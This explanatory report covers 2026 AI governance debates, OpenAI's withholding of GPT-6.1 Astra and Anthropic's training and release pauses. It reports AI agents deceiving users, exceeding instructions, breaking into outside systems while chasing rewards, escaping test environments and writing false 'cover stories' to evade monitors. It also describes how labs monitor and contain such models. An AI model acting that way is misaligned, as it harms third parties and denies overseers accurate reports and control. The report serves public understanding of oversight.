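In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits on development, based partly on pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responds to that proposal. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and researchers often convert it into a number called perplexity. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely words. Both men were writing about voluntary limits, but regulators might also be able to use a measure that is good enough for labs to decide when to stop, in their case to decide when a law should apply.

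Kaplan values loss as a research tool and shared Anthropic's own figures, but he gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. His main objection is that loss doesn't capture what models learn through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

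A lab could also make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one piece of text in 500 contains a Z and the model assigns each a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, its perplexity rises by about 10%, but it can still write code or plan an attack. They would still accept a perplexity limit as one part of a wider system.

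Kaplan's remaining worry is that such a limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He would therefore track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, alongside loss. These measures are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but they are harder to check from outside because the last one depends on what happens inside the lab. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that independent evaluators based at the company verify similar measurements.

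### Disputes over a capability threshold

There is no accepted unit for measuring AI capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the problem to measuring heat without a proper temperature scale. An extra point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial or an enormous gain, whereas an extra degree Celsius always means the same increase. Composite indexes have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 swapped places on Epoch's scale depending on which tasks were used, so a legal threshold set between their scores would have applied to a different model depending on the tasks.

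Tests also become too easy as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that developers used to cite low scores as proof that their models were not yet dangerous, but that by early 2026 models were reaching the top of even the testing organisation METR's set of long tasks. When a model passes every task, the result shows only that its ability is above the highest level the test can measure.

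A legal threshold would also reverse the incentive behind Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry, because a lab that wants to avoid regulation benefits from a low score. The lab could test the model at low effort, with filters on or with poor tools. A regulator would have to specify the effort, tools and safeguards, and have someone without a stake in the result run the test.

A sensible rule would use training compute to select which developers to examine, then set their duties according to what their models can do. The AI Act comes closest to this. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as training becomes more efficient, without new legislation. California's department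 can only recommend changes to lawmakers. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure.

### Who benefits from the duties and who pays

In California and New York, the public can read a safety framework and a report on each covered model, but little about safety incidents. Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws and publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Large developers also file summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public won't see them. These summaries may matter more as labs keep stronger models to themselves. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, the latest well ahead of Fable 5.2.

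Labs can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. California and New York both require them to explain each type of redaction, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. This seems a fair compromise, because an investigator can later check whether a company hid a trade secret or something embarrassing, though readers can't appeal a redaction.

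Small developers face little risk under the state laws. A company with $20 million in revenue that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to produce a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The EU threshold has no revenue test, so the same company would face the systemic-risk duties there above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state threshold. But a small company can now build a dangerous model that falls below all of these thresholds, and according to SB 53's preamble, smaller developers may need regulation in future.

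Europeans worry about getting models late. In April 2025, Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld the models from people and companies based in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began four months later, so those duties alone can't explain Meta's decision. The duties need not delay a launch, since most of the paperwork is due on launch day and the Commission doesn't have to approve it. But a company like Juniper could be fined $60 million in the EU, compared with $1 million in California, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend launching in America first.

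The laws' greatest benefit to developers is predictability. Juniper could work out almost every deadline above from the published texts before buying any chips, whereas OpenAI learned shortly before the GPT-5.6 preview that officials would approve its customers. Businesses that buy AI benefit less, because none of the three laws requires a developer to keep a model available or give notice before retiring it.

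### Attempts to override state law

Congress could override these state rules with a national law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House would still let states enforce general laws on fraud, child safety and consumer protection.

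In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois had just passed its own frontier bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted, so developers could expect more state rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. The institute wanted it to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

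In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set national standards for model cards, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. The audits would go beyond what California and New York now require. Presidents have less power over state AI laws than Congress does. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can override a state AI law, and has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

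California and New York can each let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own. This would spare the developer some duplicate paperwork, but its other duties under state law would remain.

### Whether governments should be able to block a release

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for stricter rules than any American law contained. It argued that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. At least one independent evaluator would review each developer's risk reports. The rules would apply above 10²⁵ operations, but only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research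 spending. Anthropic also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong.

California's vetoed bill and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would both have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York later removed its prohibition by amendment. In the EU, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing, though a recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

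The White House is the most important opponent, since it prefers a light national standard and its June order disclaimed any mandatory licence. Critics can also cite Anthropic's commercial interests, as Dean Ball did over Fable 5's hidden limits, and a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a growing rival. The size test answers much of this criticism, because the proposal would bind Anthropic and its largest competitors but exempt most start-ups, though it helps less with a rival that has only just become large enough to be covered.

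A harder objection is that officials could misuse the power to block releases. They blocked Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose importance outsiders still can't judge, and a new statute might make such orders easier to defend in court. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and proposes safeguards against overreach, including the option of starting with a lighter approach. But officials have already restricted two companies' models without such a law, so a statute with published criteria and prompt court review would give developers more protection than they had in June. The statute would still have to define a significant risk of catastrophe, which can't be done in terms of computing power. The evidence would have to come from capability tests, which are themselves disputed, and officials would need an answer before the launch date.

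## Models held back: GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's release pause

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It acted on concerns its own researchers had raised. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Both companies still had stronger models in-house than any they sold.

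### The behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

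Persistence is useful in an AI agent unless someone has put the obstacle there on purpose. Suppose an agent collecting a firm's sales figures finds a folder it can't open. The firm wants it to find another route if the link is broken, but to stop and ask if a manager has locked the folder. If the agent gets in anyway, falsely claiming it had permission does more damage, because nobody knows there is a problem to fix.

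Anthropic had a different problem with Mythos Preview. It restricted that model because of what users might do with it, so it could limit access to users it trusted. GPT-6.1 Astra might have overstepped while working for an honest customer, and vetting customers would not have prevented that.

OpenAI's objection was not to the model's hacking ability either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, had already rated the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that month, with stronger safeguards.

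### The incidents before the decision

During an internal test over the summer, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents had been seeking a high score, not following a longer-term scheme.

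Both OpenAI and Anthropic traced such behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model that can earn rewards by cheating may learn to cheat. For example, an agent that has to solve a hacking puzzle may find it easier to steal the answer from someone's server.

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which called it the company's most aligned model.

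Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models about a week before it pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also apologised for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems, according to Young (2026), in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*.

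A perfect score on the new test therefore did not mean that OpenAI had solved the problem for the next version. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford explained that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause, so developers also need evidence from other situations.

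### What had changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. The Associated Press wrote "delaying", while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the launch cancelled. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

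OpenAI again rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and as High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so it did not solve the problem by releasing a weaker model. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model launched with Astra, fell below the High level for self-improvement.

By 26 October the company's tests covered the behaviour at issue. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that day for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, lists tests that include respecting warnings, avoiding deceptive interactions with users, and leaving a honeypot (a deliberately tempting target) alone during difficult hacking problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on "blocker deception" and on use of the models inside the company. These are the right subjects, but Barez's warning applies to them too. The most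 convincing evidence would come from new tests written by outsiders that OpenAI had never used in training.

Outsiders found and helped to fix a different fault. SecureBio received versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards on 26 October, and describes the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request on that test.

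Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if an attacker had got past the classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch. The review shows that a short outside check can improve a product, but SecureBio tested for biological misuse, not the deception that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's three measures

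Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The measures affect different stages of a model's lifecycle.

| Measure | What stops | What can continue | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of the next model | Other research, and sale of existing models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
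| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Internal use, and sale of existing models | Until the misuse filters are good enough |
| Research wait | Using a new model that "advances the frontier" to improve the capabilities of future ones | Safety testing, and research with older models | 14 days after training each such model, as an experiment |

Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had happened prompted the delay.

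News coverage sometimes treated the first two measures as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, began by describing a six-week delay to a model's release. But the release pause Amodei describes has no end date. Anthropic could release an already trained model before January if the filters are ready, or hold it back until long after pretraining of its successor has begun.

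The release pause also shows how quickly a filter can become inadequate. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 with filters that blocked far fewer requests than before, and said they were as robust as the old ones. Amodei objected that the filters did not yet meet the standard more capable models require. Both statements can be true, because a request that slips through does more harm when a stronger model answers it.

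The pause leaves customers waiting for an unknown time, but they can still use Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has promised to keep available until at least November 2027. Business customers can plan around a published date more easily than around a standard that only Anthropic can judge.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the same delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

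The figures differ so much because Amodei was counting only the time until one training run starts. Anthropic's researchers can spend those six weeks finding better training methods and improving existing models, so the company makes up most of the lost time later.

The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work would be delayed by about four weeks. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact numbers.

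The wait matters more as models improve. If a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, using the old one for 14 more days sets the lab back 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. That is about three days if the new model makes research 30% faster, and seven if it doubles the speed. The delay recurs with every model that triggers the wait, whereas Anthropic has delayed only one training run.

Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier. A lab that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the wait, even if those steps added up to a large advance. Amodei wants a legal waiting period that would start at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay automated AI research by about two months, but only on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement.

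Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. That is reasonable, but it depends on an employee taking a personal risk.

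The figure of two or three days also doesn't measure the delay's main purpose, which is to make Anthropic's weights much harder to steal. If Anthropic does that in the six weeks, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the next model arrives almost on schedule, but it will have achieved very little if security is no better in January. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress was unsatisfactory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, had told Nolan in September that companies needed to use such pauses to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

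### Why a withheld model can still do harm

Keeping a model like GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company prevents outside customers from misusing it and keeps a badly behaved agent away from millions of people's files and accounts. Those large benefits are good reasons to withhold it, but several other dangers remain.

The model can escape control during testing or internal work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments over the summer, and that some hacked real systems.

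Anthropic's cases included Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the British institute's tests. Anthropic said the model first believed it was in a simulation and held to that belief even after it saw evidence that it was on the live internet. The company called this pattern "motivated reasoning".

Anthropic responded by pausing outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Pausing the outside tests reduced one risk but increased another, because outside testers could not look for dangerous abilities during the pause.

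Both companies have since tightened their controls. OpenAI's monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to stop the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen and ends the task. Anthropic also now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and has moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, so blocking an action before it happens seems safer than reviewing it afterwards, provided the system detects the attempt.

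A thief could also steal the weights of a model used only inside the company. Such a model may be a better target than a released one if it is the company's strongest. OpenAI's rules for Critical models reflect this danger by requiring stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

Internal use also speeds up research, including work on the next model. The High rating for self-improvement means OpenAI takes this effect seriously in GPT-6.2 Astra. Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic kept the full Fable 5 for its own research, and his complaint applies more strongly when outsiders cannot use a model at all.

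The public can benefit from an unreleased model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and everyone can read the proof. But Anthropic chose the problem, and a university with a different question has to wait for a release or persuade someone at the company to put it to the model.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed "full internal deployment" of a frontier model and restricted the model's use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This restriction and the 14-day wait address the risks of internal use more directly than the release pause does, because a company that refuses to sell a model can still let thousands of copies work on its own code.

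### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

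Their technical worry was that the usual ways of supervising a model were failing. Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid it altogether or wrote a false "cover story". In the sales example, the agent might write that it was looking for a backup copy while breaking into the locked folder.

People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. In one version, a lab would keep the model and sell products built on it for business, science or mathematics. This would limit what customers could do with the model, but it would not help with the problem the sources had described, because the company would still be running a model it could not reliably control.

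An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said their leaders no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how senior they are or what share of the staff agrees with them. Two dozen people could be a small minority at companies of this size.

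An earlier open letter is firmer evidence that concern is widespread. In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Executives and staff therefore agreed publicly that they might need to slow down. The dispute in November was about whether executives would do so before a government made them.

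### Who can check the lab's judgement

Only OpenAI and its chosen testers could examine GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas anyone could download Llama 4 and discover that it was not the model Meta had entered on the leaderboard. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but said that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Barez also welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

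A lab can make mistakes that outsiders would never notice. It can withhold a useful model because of a faulty test, exaggerate a danger to impress customers, or correctly decide that a model is too dangerous to sell and then use it carelessly internally.

The labs' main answer has been embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Johnson also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as embedded evaluators, but under Anthropic's October update, its other evaluators got less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

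OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within each agreed scope |
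| Company's power over the text | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information |
| Timing of publication | No veto over reports | OpenAI may request a delay |

Anthropic's arrangement looks better for finding unexpected problems. An assessor whom OpenAI has asked to study deception may never see how the company guards its weights, whereas someone with an employee's access at Anthropic can follow a rumour from one team to another. OpenAI's arrangement uses four organisations with different methods, so they are less likely to all miss the same fault. METR works at both companies, so it may notice if one tolerates behaviour that the other would treat as an emergency, although confidentiality could limit what it can say.

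The comparison with bank examiners is too flattering to both labs. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, who have a regulator's powers. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep the evaluators or act on what they find. An organisation that depends on a lab's fees also has a reason to avoid findings that could end the contract. Each report should therefore state who paid for the work and how many passages the company removed.

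Reports also have to arrive in time to be useful. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the launch, but it had given them to OpenAI beforehand, when the company could still change the model. A model for internal use has no launch date, so testing it has no obvious deadline. Both labs had also asked METR to review the summer's incidents. Such reviews help labs learn from a failure but come too late to prevent it.

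Amodei's proposed law would fill some of these gaps. It would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block internal use or commercial release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports all of this but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable, because so little is known yet about how to measure such risks.

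### Pressure from rivals, investors and critics

A lab that holds a model back gives its rivals time to catch up. Nolan described two companies, each trying to look more careful about safety than the other without slowing down so much that customers left for a more capable product. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

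Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's precautions, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's presence at the frontier also encourages others to build powerful AI faster, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best current precautions are inadequate. OpenAI has also appointed embedded assessors, as Amodei would have hoped, but Anthropic's example may not have been the cause, because the summer's break-ins had given OpenAI another strong reason to do so.

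Anthropic also answers to shareholders. It announced the delays less than two weeks after its stock market debut, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Investors who bought shares to profit from new models now own part of a company that has paused their release for an unstated period. A serious accident could cost these investors far more than a late launch, but it may never happen, whereas a late launch affects the next quarter's sales.

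Critics say Anthropic is doing too little. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and by 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000. Some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

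The organisers also cited a decision from February 2026. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic weakened its promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The November delay partly answers this criticism, because Anthropic did slow down when it judged its security inadequate. But under the old promise, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met its condition for stopping. Now the company chooses when to pause and resume, and nobody else can hold it to either decision.

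The AI Futures Project wants a much longer halt. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because it thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and that America's lead is much shorter. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks that talk of slowing down misses the point, and wants governments to set enforceable limits on how companies develop AI. Adler more modestly wants pauses that outsiders can predict and verify, and that apply to every leading lab.
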